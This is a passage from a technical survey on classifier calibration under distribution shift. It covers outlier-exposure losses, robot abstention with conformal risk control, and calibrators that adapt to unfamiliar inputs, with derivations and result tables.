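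Those probabilities can reflect uncertainty that has no bearing on whether the task succeeds. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that is moving while holding nothing. Whether the gripper is open doesn't matter then, but if human demonstrators opened and closed it at random, the model will be very uncertain about it even when the task is certain to succeed. The paper therefore calibrates against the final outcome, with a Brier score at each step of the task. Calibration is needed because the success rates it cites for tasks outside the training data are only 30% to 60%.

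*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) gives robots the option to abstain. Some robot systems generate several candidate movements and carry out the one that a scoring model rates highest, even if all of them are bad. BOKBO checks that movement with a small network that predicts whether it will exceed a limit on contact force. The network's inputs include camera features, the arm's position, the movement and the task. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, the robot does not act.

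Conformal risk control sets the threshold, much as in the driving example. Of the $n$ decisions in a calibration set, the share that the robot executes and gets wrong must be at most $\varepsilon - 1/(n+1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $n = 375$, that allows up to 17 unsafe executions.

Singh and colleagues state the guarantee for the share of *executed* movements that are unsafe, but the rule only limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If the robot acts on 78% of decisions and 5% of all decisions are both executed and unsafe, then 6.4% of its executed movements are unsafe. This gap can widen as the robot abstains more often. In practice, the share of executed movements that were unsafe was usually within 5%, but it exceeded 5% on 14% of the random splits of the data.

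The method did reduce the danger on familiar simulated tasks:

| Rule | Unsafe share of executed movements | Decisions executed | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0.086 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary held-out threshold | 0.034 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| BOKBO | 0.031 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Perfect abstention | 0.000 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

An ordinary threshold chosen on held-out data did almost as well as BOKBO on average, but its results varied much more. The upper limit on its unsafe share was 0.143, compared with 0.061 for BOKBO.

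Singh and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among the candidate movements could indicate risk with less computation, but it had almost no correlation with unsafe movements (−0.007). Unlike the members of an ensemble, these candidates all come from one network, with random noise added to its output, and their disagreement mostly reflected the amount of noise (a correlation of 0.98). Disagreement was somewhat informative when the candidates came from the model's own random sampling instead.

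The four shifted tests changed the sampling temperature, the objects, the amount of noise, or the whole set of tasks.

| Test | Median unsafe share | Splits within 5% | Decisions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.027 | 86% | 0.78 |
| Higher temperature | 0.041 | 81% | 0.71 |
| New objects | 0.038 | 78% | 0.69 |
| More noise than in calibration | 0.087 | 34% | 0.84 |
| Spatial tasks after object tasks | 0.044 | 79% | 0.72 |

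According to the abstract, the results hold under four shifts, but in the table the median stays within 5% on only three. With more noise, the share of unsafe movements more than tripled, yet the robot abstained less often than on familiar tasks. On the other three shifts it abstained more often, as it should.

In a harder test, Singh and colleagues trained the risk network on seven tasks and applied it to three unfamiliar ones, all among the riskier tasks. The median unsafe share was 0.052 for a bottle of tomato sauce, 0.057 for milk and 0.094 for ketchup. They count the limit as respected on two of the three, although all three medians exceed 0.05. All of these experiments took place in simulation, and it is still unknown whether the force limits carry over to a real robot.

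## One training loss for familiar and unknown images

Ordinary training doesn't penalize a classifier for being confident on unknown classes, because the training set contains none. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a network trained only on trucks and cars may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog has some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars. One remedy is to add pictures of other things, called outliers, to the training set and penalize confidence on them.

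The loss then has two parts. The classification term is the usual cross-entropy, which is another name for the log-loss, on labelled images. The outlier penalty measures how far the output on outliers departs from equal probabilities, and a number λ sets its weight. If $f_k(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ for image $x$, and $y$ is the true class, the loss is

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\bigl[-\ln f_y(x)\bigr]}_{\text{classification}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln f_k(x)\Bigr]}_{\text{outlier penalty}}$$

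Here $f_k$ is the classifier's output for class $k$, whereas $f$ without a subscript in the first section was the chance that an image belongs to a known class. With ten classes, the penalty on an outlier is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets 0.1. It rises to 4.15 if one class gets 0.91 and the other nine get 0.01 each.

### What perfect training would produce

The classification term pushes confidence up and the penalty pushes it down, so it looks as if the two must conflict. Whether they do depends on the image. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be how common an image like $x$ is among the labelled images, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ how common it is among the outliers, and $p(k|x)$ the true probability of class $k$ for a labelled image that looks like this. The image's contribution to the loss is

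$$-\sum_{k} w_k \ln f_k, \qquad w_k = p_{\text{in}}\,p(k|x) + \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}}{K}.$$

The outputs must sum to one. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one class to another can't reduce the loss, which means that $w_k/f_k$ is the same for every class. The best output is therefore each weight divided by the sum of the weights:

$$f_k = \frac{p_{\text{in}}\,p(k|x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}/K}{p_{\text{in}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}}$$

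If no outlier looks like $x$, then $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0 and the formula gives $p(k|x)$, as ordinary training would. If no labelled image looks like $x$, it gives every class $1/K$. So if the two sets of images don't overlap, the penalty doesn't worsen calibration on familiar images.

It does lower confidence where they overlap. Take ten classes, an image for which $p_{\text{in}}$ and $\lambda p_{\text{out}}$ are in the ratio 3 to 1, and a top class with a true probability of 0.9 among labelled images. The best output is

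$$\frac{3 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1}{3+1} = 0.70.$$

If one in four such images is unknown, the chance that the answer is right is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. The remaining 0.025 is the excess from using the uniform output as a target, as Bitterwolf and colleagues showed.

On the familiar images of this kind, the classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.70, so a tester who looked only at these images would call it underconfident. On the unknown images, the same confidence is 0.70 too high. No classifier could give the two groups different confidences, because by assumption they look the same. Raising confidence to 0.90 would correct the underconfidence on the familiar images but increase the overconfidence on the unknown ones.

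Some other ways of reducing overconfidence do create a conflict, because they lower confidence on every training image. Label smoothing, for example, mixes each correct label with a small share $\varepsilon$ of the uniform distribution. The loss is then lowest when the model outputs $(1-\varepsilon)\,p(k|x) + \varepsilon/K$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten classes, an image whose label is 99% certain gets a confidence of only 0.90. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) object in *Selective Learning* that such methods try to raise and lower confidence on the same images. They instead treat the training set itself as a mixture of images the model can learn and outliers it can't, and reduce confidence mainly on the outliers. Outlier training creates a similar separation by adding other images.

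### The assumed share of unknown images

Both terms of the loss are averages, so λ does not depend on how many outliers the designer collected. It acts as the assumed ratio of unknown to familiar images. A λ of 1/9 corresponds to 10% of images being unknown, and a λ of 1 corresponds to half.

The assumption matters most when the classifier can't tell familiar images from unknown ones. Suppose 90% of inputs are familiar, the classifier gets 95% of those right, and the other 10% are unknown but look just like them. The best confidence for every image is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If 40% of the images in use are unknown instead, accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and the classifier is overconfident by 0.285 only because the mix of images has changed.

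The table gives the confidence that a ten-class classifier would learn in this situation with a uniform target.

| λ | Assumed unknown share | Learned confidence | Accuracy if 10% are unknown | Accuracy if 40% are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.57 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 0.667 | 0.855 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.525 | 0.855 | 0.57 |

No single setting is right for both familiar and unknown images. This applies to cross-entropy and any other proper scoring rule, including one used as a reinforcement-learning reward, because the expected score is best when the model's confidence equals the true probability for the mix of images in training.

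A system with a separate "none of these" output can correct for a new share of unknown images without retraining. In the example, that output would be 0.10, so the odds that the image is unknown are 1:9. The odds for images in general have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. Multiplying the image's odds by six gives 2:3, a probability of 0.40, and confidence in the top class falls to the correct 0.57. A uniform target doesn't allow this correction, because an output of 0.55 might come from an ambiguous familiar image or from a clear one with many unknown look-alikes, and only the second should be corrected. Even with a separate output, somebody has to estimate the new share.

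Researchers have mostly chosen λ to detect unknown images well. That is reasonable for a detector, but AUROC can stay high even when the confidences would be right only if unknown images were far more common than they are.

### Generated images, noise and photographs

Much of the work on this loss concerns which outliers to use. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Kimin Lee and three colleagues began with existing datasets and measured the share of unknown images that a detector rejects when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. When they used CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers for a classifier of house numbers, rejection of indoor and outdoor scenes from LSUN, which was not used in training, rose from 46% to 100%. When they instead used house numbers as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, it rejected 99.8% of other house numbers, but its rejection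 of LSUN scenes fell from 14.0% to 10.5%.

The likely reason is that house numbers are all alike and look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10. A network can learn to recognize them without learning anything about the boundaries of the animal and vehicle classes. A small experiment with two classes of points in a plane supports this. When Lee and colleagues scattered 100 outliers over a wide area, the classifier remained overconfident near the two classes. When they placed the same number of outliers closer to the classes, it was confident only where it had training data.

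They therefore trained a generator to produce outliers close to the familiar images. It is part of a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The usual objective rewards images that pass as real. They added a term that rewards images on which the classifier's output is nearly uniform, which pushes the generator towards the edges of the familiar classes. They trained the classifier and the generator in alternation. With generated outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 39% of the LSUN scenes, and the house-number classifier rejected 99%. Accuracy on familiar images did not fall. These results are probably too favourable, though, because they chose the settings for each test, including the weight of the penalty, using 1,000 images from that test's unknown set.

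Hein and colleagues used noise as outliers to avoid any assumption about the unknown classes. They made half of the outliers by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random values, then blurred them all and restored the contrast. They call this training confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Their penalty is the logarithm of the top class's probability instead of the cross-entropy to uniform. Both penalties are lowest at the uniform output on images that are plainly outliers, but they differ where outliers overlap with training images. In the 3-to-1 example, the best confidence is 0.85 under their penalty and 0.70 under the cross-entropy to uniform, while the true value is 0.675. The difference matters little in their experiments because noise hardly overlaps with photographs.

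CEDA trained the network to have low confidence on noise images, but not on slightly altered versions of them. A CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the minimum for ten classes. But when Hein and colleagues searched for small changes to the noise that would raise confidence, the mean rose to 0.99.

Their second method, ACET, includes this search in training. For each noise image, it takes 40 small steps towards higher confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then applies the penalty to the resulting image. Mean confidence on the altered noise fell to 0.11, even when the search ran for 200 steps. The theorem about ReLU networks still applies to ACET, so multiplying the pixels by a large enough number makes confidence approach 1. ACET does make such images harder to find within the valid range. The share of scaled and clipped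 noise images with confidence above 95% dropped from 99.9% to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but was still 50% for the house-number network.

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used large collections of real images and the loss given at the start of this section, with λ set to 0.5. The method is still called outlier exposure. It improved detection on most unknown sets, but made almost no difference for unknown classes very close to the known ones, such as new types of scene for a classifier already trained on hundreds of types.

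Real images can also include the known classes by accident. The *outlier exposure* code repository of Hendrycks and colleagues offers a set of 300,000 images with the CIFAR classes removed. Even a little contamination can lower confidence on the known classes. Suppose that 1% of the outliers are cats, that cats make up a tenth of the labelled images, and that λ is 0.5. For cat images, the ratio of $p_{\text{in}}$ to $\lambda p_{\text{out}}$ is then 20 to 1, and a cat that deserves a confidence of 0.95 would get 0.91.

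### Results from 2025 and 2026

Outlier exposure is still a standard method, and newer versions mostly change the outliers or their targets. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the uniform target discards useful information. For example, suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and trucks, and the outlier is a school bus. A bus resembles a truck more than a cat, but the uniform target gives all three classes the same probability. AOE takes the network's own output on the outlier, softens it with a temperature above 1, and uses the result as the target. The temperature is learned during training, which pushes it toward values that make the target nearly uniform.

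Their comparison uses the second version of OpenOOD and a small network, ResNet-18. The table gives AUROC for softmax confidence after ordinary training and for two kinds of outlier training.

| Familiar images | Training | Near unknowns | Far unknowns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.880 | 0.907 | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | AOE | 0.956 | 0.970 | 94.8% |
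| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.803 | 0.778 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 0.883 | 0.814 | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | AOE | 0.883 | 0.860 | 76.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary | 0.833 | 0.901 | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | Outlier exposure | 0.845 | 0.882 | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | AOE | 0.856 | 0.892 | 86.5% |

As in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, part of the large gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 probably comes from outliers and near test images sharing a source, here Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet-200, where the outliers are the other 800 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure added about one point on near unknowns and lost about two on far ones. AOE recovered some of that loss but still did slightly worse on far unknowns than ordinary training. LogitNorm, which limits the size of the logits during training and uses no outliers, reached 0.933 on the far sets but only 0.822 on the near ones. Wan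 and colleagues call outlier methods the most effective kind, which is true of their CIFAR results but not of the ImageNet-200 results.

They also tested a method that assigns outliers to an extra class. It detected unknown images about as well as outlier exposure, with AUROCs of 0.842 on the near sets and 0.898 on the far sets for ImageNet-200. A designer can therefore avoid the excess confidence that comes with the uniform target, with little loss in detection.

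AOE makes that excess larger because its target gives the look-alike class more probability than the $1/K$ that the uniform target contributes to the overlap formula. If the softened target gave the top class 0.3 in the 3-to-1 example, the best output would be 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the uniform target and a true chance of 0.675. A school bus is not a truck, so a calibrated classifier should give "truck" as little probability as it can. The main results cover accuracy and detection but not calibration, so they don't show how much this matters in practice.

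Choosing outliers is harder outside these benchmarks. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests both outlier exposure and an extra class on images of plant diseases, and describes knowing and labelling the unknown images in advance as a strong and demanding assumption. It also notes that outlier exposure can fine-tune an existing classifier, whereas adding a class disrupted the classifier's learned features, so that method had to start again from a general pretrained network. *GAFD-CC* (2025) cites the need for representative outliers as a reason to prefer methods that don't change training.

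### Both goals measured on the same networks

Few studies of outlier training report both calibration on familiar images and detection of unknown ones. Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration, but on a test set that was half familiar and half unknown, so we can't tell from the pooled error how calibration changed on the familiar half.

Hein and colleagues report accuracy and mean confidence for each network, which allows a rough check. The expected calibration error is at least the difference between the two, and may be higher if overconfidence in some bins cancels underconfidence in others.

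| Trained on | Training | Confidence minus accuracy, familiar | Mean confidence, house numbers | Mean confidence, the other CIFAR set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.038 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | CEDA | 0.035 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 0.032 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.071 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | CEDA | 0.061 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 0.050 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

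The results show no sign of a trade-off. Confidence on house numbers fell by about half or more, and the gap on familiar images shrank a little. But the last column shows why this is weak evidence. Noise barely overlaps with photographs, so the formula predicts no harm on familiar images, and training on noise made almost no difference for the unknown classes that do resemble them.

Tack and colleagues provide a harder test, although they use a different loss and their outliers are rotated copies of the training images. Their method, CSI, uses contrastive learning, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of other images apart. CSI also pushes rotated copies away from the originals. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the resulting features and uses the classifier's softmax confidence as the detection score.

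| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | ECE, familiar | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.064 | 0.886 | 0.858 |
| Contrastive | 93.8% | 0.056 | 0.973 | 0.886 |
| CSI | 94.8% | 0.044 | 0.965 | 0.905 |
| CSI, averaged over four rotations | 96.1% | 0.035 | 0.979 | 0.922 |

Both goals improved together, even for the similar classes of CIFAR-100. On a set of 30 ImageNet classes, CSI cut ECE from 0.051 to 0.026 and raised AUROC on all eight unknown sets. Better features can evidently help with both familiar and unknown images. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the rotated copies, since contrastive learning alone gave part of it and accuracy also rose. The comparison also omits temperature scaling, which might have lowered the ordinary network's ECE just as far.

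Detection got worse when Tack and colleagues added external outliers to their contrastive loss. They attribute this to the loss also training the model to tell the outliers apart from one another, which does not help detection.

A more direct test of the trade-off would use outliers close to the known classes and raise λ in steps, reporting calibration error on familiar images and confidence on unknown ones at each step.

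### Where the conflict comes from

In principle, one loss can work for both familiar and unknown images. If the training data include outliers in the right proportion and the network has a separate output for "none of these", the loss is lowest when each known class gets its true probability of being right. Calibration within each group is still impossible where familiar and unknown images look the same, because the picture lacks the information to tell them apart, and no other loss would supply it. In a real network, calibration on one group can also conflict with calibration on the other, because the data are limited and the network fails to separate some images that a better one could.

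Shifted images are the clearest case of limited data. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using Tiny ImageNet pictures as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the unknown sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%.

This is unsurprising, because the loss has no term for images that look strange but still have a correct answer. Suppose a foggy photograph looks more like the outliers than like the clean labelled images, so that $p_{\text{in}}$ and $\lambda p_{\text{out}}$ are in the ratio 1 to 3, and that a classifier could get 60% of such photographs right. With ten classes, the confidence that minimizes the training loss is (0.6 + 0.3)/4, or about 0.23. This confidence is far too low if hardly any foggy photographs in use are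 of unknown classes. Adding labelled foggy photographs to the classification term would raise $p_{\text{in}}$ for such images, and therefore the confidence, but only for the shifts that the designer thought to include.

An extra class depends on its examples in the same way. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

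Li and colleagues also measured how well networks separate familiar from unknown images when the training data do not limit the detector. They fitted a linear classifier to the features of networks pretrained on large collections, using examples of both ImageNet and an unknown set, which no real detector would have in advance. On ImageNet-OOD, the cleaner set of unknown objects, this classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the largest version of DINOv2. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is true for a linear classifier on those features. But another network might learn features that separate the images better, and in their tests the error fell with scale, though very slowly. The best practical detector they tried did considerably worse than the linear classifier, and much of the difference came from not knowing which features would matter for the unknown classes.

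## Calibrators that respond to how unfamiliar an input is

Outlier training has to happen before anyone knows what unfamiliar images a system will receive. A calibrator can adjust a classifier's confidence after training without changing the classifier. Temperature scaling is one such calibrator, but it applies the same adjustment to every image. The methods in this section base the adjustment on how unfamiliar an image, or a batch of images, appears to be.

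### Reject or classify

The usual approach adds a detector that gives each image an unfamiliarity score $u$, such as its average distance to the most similar familiar images in the network's feature space. If the score reaches a threshold $\theta$, the system answers "none of these". Otherwise it classifies the image and reports the temperature-scaled softmax confidence. Designers often set $\theta$ at the 95th percentile of the scores on familiar validation images, so that the system rejects the 5% of those images that look least familiar.

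Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz have three objections to this:

- The detector and the classifier can't correct each other. The system may reject an image that the classifier would find easy, or insist on classifying one of an unknown class, because of a small error in the score.
- Every rejection has total confidence. An image just above the threshold gets a probability of 1 for "none of these", and an image just below it gets 0.
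- Nothing corrects a badly scaled score, such as one that rises too slowly on unknown images.

Because its confidence is all-or-nothing, the system rejects 5% of familiar images with complete confidence and is wrong about every one of them. These errors alone add about 0.05 to the ECE on familiar images. They also make the log-loss infinite, because the true class gets a probability of 0.

### One softmax over K+1 outputs

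Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration, turns the unfamiliarity score into one more logit. It works with any trained classifier and any score:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature on familiar validation images.
2. Compute the score of each validation image and find the 95th percentile, $\theta$.
3. Relabel every validation image above $\theta$ as class $K+1$, which stands for "none of these".
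4. Find a function $\tau$ that converts scores to logits, by minimizing cross-entropy on the relabelled set.
5. For a new image, apply one softmax to the $K$ temperature-scaled logits and $\tau(u)$ together.

The probability of "none of these" is then

$$p_{K+1} = \frac{e^{\tau(u)}}{e^{\tau(u)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The example is a classifier for cows and camels with $\theta = 10$ and, for simplicity, an assumed fitted function $\tau(u) = u - 8$. Each of the last two columns lists the probabilities of cow, camel and "none of these", in that order.

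| Image | Logits | Score $u$ | Reject or classify | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cow | 4, 0 | 5 | 0.98, 0.02, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |
| Clear cow on a beach | 4, 0 | 10.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81, 0.01, 0.18 |
| Blurred cow or camel | 0.5, 0 | 9.5 | 0.62, 0.38, 0 | 0.23, 0.14, 0.63 |
| Screwdriver | 1, 0 | 14 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.99 |

The unified rule now accepts the cow on the beach, because the classifier's strong evidence outweighs a score slightly over the threshold. But it now rejects the blurred animal, because weak logits leave more probability for the extra output even when the image is only ambiguous between two known classes.

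Large logits can also outweigh the score when they shouldn't. Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's logits can grow without limit far from the training data, so $\tau(u)$ must grow faster than the logits for the system to reject such inputs. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz recommend choosing a score with this property.

The extra output is fitted without any images from unknown classes. The fitting instead uses unusual familiar images as examples of "none of these", and they make up 5% of the set only because the designer chose the 95th percentile. An output of 0.63 is therefore not an estimate of how often images that receive it will belong to unknown classes in use.

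Whether a validation image gets the new label depends only on whether its score is above $\theta$, so a completely flexible $\tau$ could fit these labels perfectly by jumping from a very low value to a very high one at $\theta$. This would recreate the reject-or-classify rule. The outputs are soft only to the extent that $\tau$ is too constrained to jump this sharply.

### Results on ImageNet

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested the method on a ResNet-50, using half of ImageNet's validation images for fitting and half for testing. The correct answer is the known class on shifted images and "none of these" on unknown ones. The table gives ECE for two unfamiliarity scores: the largest logit with its sign reversed, and the distance to the nearest neighbours.

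| Test images | Largest logit, reject or classify | Largest logit, unified | Neighbours, reject or classify | Neighbours, unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.073 | 0.065 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.480 | 0.476 | 0.550 | 0.566 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.545 | 0.574 |
| NINCO (near unknowns) | 0.403 | 0.370 | 0.351 | 0.310 |
| SSB-hard (near unknowns) | 0.518 | 0.494 | 0.499 | 0.482 |
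| Plants (far unknowns) | 0.226 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.146 |
| Textures (far unknowns) | 0.298 | 0.257 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| OpenImage-O (far unknowns) | 0.286 | 0.236 | 0.219 | 0.175 |

The unified method lowered ECE on familiar images and on all the unknown sets. It did little for shifted images, and with the neighbour score it made calibration worse on both corrupted photographs and renditions. Calibration also worsened on these images with a larger ResNet, but not with a vision transformer. With the largest logit, the method's error rate rose by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points on familiar and shifted images and fell by 1.7 to 3.5 points on unknown ones.

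The choice of score mattered more than how it was combined with the classifier. A score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, lowered ECE on NINCO to 0.186 even with the reject-or-classify rule. But its ECE on familiar test images was 0.214. Its error rate rose from 25% on the validation images to 34% on the test half, so it evidently rejected far more than the intended 5%.

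A second experiment restricted $\tau$ to a straight line. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz present the results as evidence that $\tau$ should be nonlinear. With ASH as the score, that seems right for unknown classes, since the share of plant images that the system wrongly accepted rose from 16% to 50%. But the straight line did far better on shifted images. It cut ECE on ImageNet-C from 0.522 to 0.224, while the nonlinear function reached only 0.520. The straight line also cut ECE on familiar images from 0.066 to 0.015. These results would be expected if the nonlinear function stays close to the hard threshold. A designer who expects fog more often than unknown objects might prefer the straight line.

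### Estimating the shift from a batch of images

Unified calibration assesses each image separately, whereas the adaptive calibrator ensemble of Zou and colleagues estimates how far a whole test set has shifted. The ensemble is based on their view that the best temperature depends on the ratio of wrong to right answers, which no one can measure on a new test set without labels.

They fit one calibrator on an ordinary calibration set and another on a much harder one. To make the hard set, they keep every image that the classifier gets wrong and add a tenth as many that it gets right. From 25,000 ImageNet photographs this leaves 5,885, on which the classifier's accuracy is 9%. The ensemble then blends the logits from the two calibrators, giving the easy one the weight

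$$\alpha = \frac{\text{mean confidence on the test images}}{\text{mean confidence on the calibration images}}$$

and the hard one the weight $1-\alpha$. For temperature scaling, this amounts to using a single temperature $T$ with

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}.$$

If the two temperatures are 1.2 and 3 and $\alpha$ is 0.64, then $T$ is about 1.5. On familiar images $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the easy calibrator almost entirely determines $T$. With a ResNet-152, $\alpha$ was 0.99 on familiar photographs, and the ECE of temperature scaling was 0.020 with or without the ensemble. The results on shifted images were as follows.

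| Test set | $\alpha$ | Temperature scaling | With ensemble | Spline | With ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, top images | 0.99 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| ImageNet-V2, threshold 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet-V2, matched frequency | 0.92 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| Renditions | 0.71 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.069 |
| Sketches | 0.64 | 0.158 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.069 |
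| Photographs chosen to be hard | 0.68 | 0.426 | 0.381 | 0.454 | 0.311 |

The Brier score also improved on the three sets with the largest shifts, so the gain doesn't depend on how ECE sorts images into bins. The ensemble worsened calibration on mildly corrupted photographs, raising ECE from temperature scaling's 0.025 to 0.030 at the lowest severity. At the highest severity, it cut ECE from 0.077 to 0.043. The reported figures show an improvement only from the third of the five severity levels upward, although Zou and colleagues describe one throughout.

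The method's main weakness is that it estimates the shift from the same confidence it is trying to correct. In the earlier example, fog cuts accuracy from 90% to 60% but leaves the logits unchanged. Mean confidence wouldn't change either, so the weight $\alpha$ would be 1 and the ensemble would correct nothing. The hard photographs come close to this case, with a slightly higher $\alpha$ than the sketches even though the uncorrected classifier's ECE was twice as high on the photographs. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may be a poor guide to some shifts, such as deliberate attacks.

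Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) had used mean confidence in a similar way in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*. They corrupt the calibration images at several intensities and fit a temperature to each version. For a new test set, they use the temperature of the version whose mean confidence is closest. The calibration and test images don't need to have the same kind of corruption. When the test images had an elastic distortion, pixelated calibration images with a matching mean confidence gave the lowest calibration error. A simpler variant fits one temperature to all the versions pooled together. It needs no test images, but its single temperature is a compromise across severities and can't adapt to the test set.

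A richer description of the test set can improve calibration. *Domain-Adaptive and Subgroup-Specific Cascaded Temperature Regression for Out-of-Distribution Calibration* (Wang, Chen and Su, 2024) summarizes the test set by the mean and variance of the predicted probabilities, separately for each predicted class and for ten levels of confidence. Neural networks trained on many altered copies of the validation set convert these statistics into a temperature for each group. On corrupted images from Tiny ImageNet, ECE was 0.217 without correction, 0.124 with temperature scaling and 0.038 with this method. The best calibrator fitted on distorted images reached 0.055.

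The method did clearly worse than a plain temperature fitted on distorted images in one case, a classifier trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers. The method's ECE was 0.050, compared with 0.008 for the plain temperature. The method also trains its networks on ECE, which is not a proper scoring rule, so a Brier score would have been a useful check.

### Learning from several domains

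A developer who already has labelled images from several sources can learn how the right temperature varies between them. Researchers call each source a domain. It might be a hospital, a camera, or one type of corruption at one severity. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, fit such a calibrator in three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature $T_k$ on the labelled images of each domain $k$.
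2. Take the features that the network's second-to-last layer computes for each image, and fit a linear regression that predicts $T_k$ from them.
3. For a new image, compute its features, predict a temperature and apply it to the logits.

The calibrator requires no domain label for a new image and no other test images. For 3D detection, Beemelmanns and colleagues use a density-based temperature that also varies with the features, but they fit it only on familiar scenes.

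The table gives the average ECE per domain, with plain temperature scaling fitted on the same pooled images for comparison. The fitting set included images from the "seen" domains, but none of the test images.

| Images and network | Seen, plain | Seen, multi-domain | Unseen, plain | Unseen, multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| ImageNet-C, vision transformer | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
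| Microscope images of cells, ResNet-50 | 0.098 | 0.029 | 0.138 | 0.053 |
| Landmarks, ResNet-50 | 0.116 | 0.099 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

The largest gains were on the cell images, where each domain is a separate laboratory experiment. This is stronger evidence than the ImageNet-C result, because on ImageNet-C the calibrator only had to interpolate between conditions in the seen domains. The seen domains were clean photographs and corruptions at severities 1 and 5, and the unseen ones were the same corruptions at severities 2 to 4. Multi-domain scaling was slightly worse than plain scaling on a minority of the domains.

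On the unseen ImageNet-C domains, the multi-domain version also reduced the average gap between a domain's mean confidence and its accuracy, from 0.040 with plain scaling to 0.017.

An uncorrected ResNet-50 had an average ECE of 0.069 on the unseen ImageNet-C domains, while the reject-or-classify systems described earlier, also built on a ResNet-50, had ECEs of about 0.5 or more on ImageNet-C. The two tests differ in several ways, but the difference is so large that confident rejection of recognisable images probably caused most of the reject-or-classify systems' error.

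Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a new domain. The bound is the sum of the error on the seen domains, the distance between the new domain and the closest mixture of seen domains, and terms for the limited sample and for how well any one calibrator could serve both. It is useful only if the new domain resembles such a mixture. Data from twenty hospitals may therefore help with calibration at a twenty-first that has similar scanners, but the bound guarantees little for a new type of scanner. The regression also has no built-in limit on its output, so it can predict an extreme temperature for features unlike any it was fitted to.

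### Calibration in every domain as a test of what a classifier relies on

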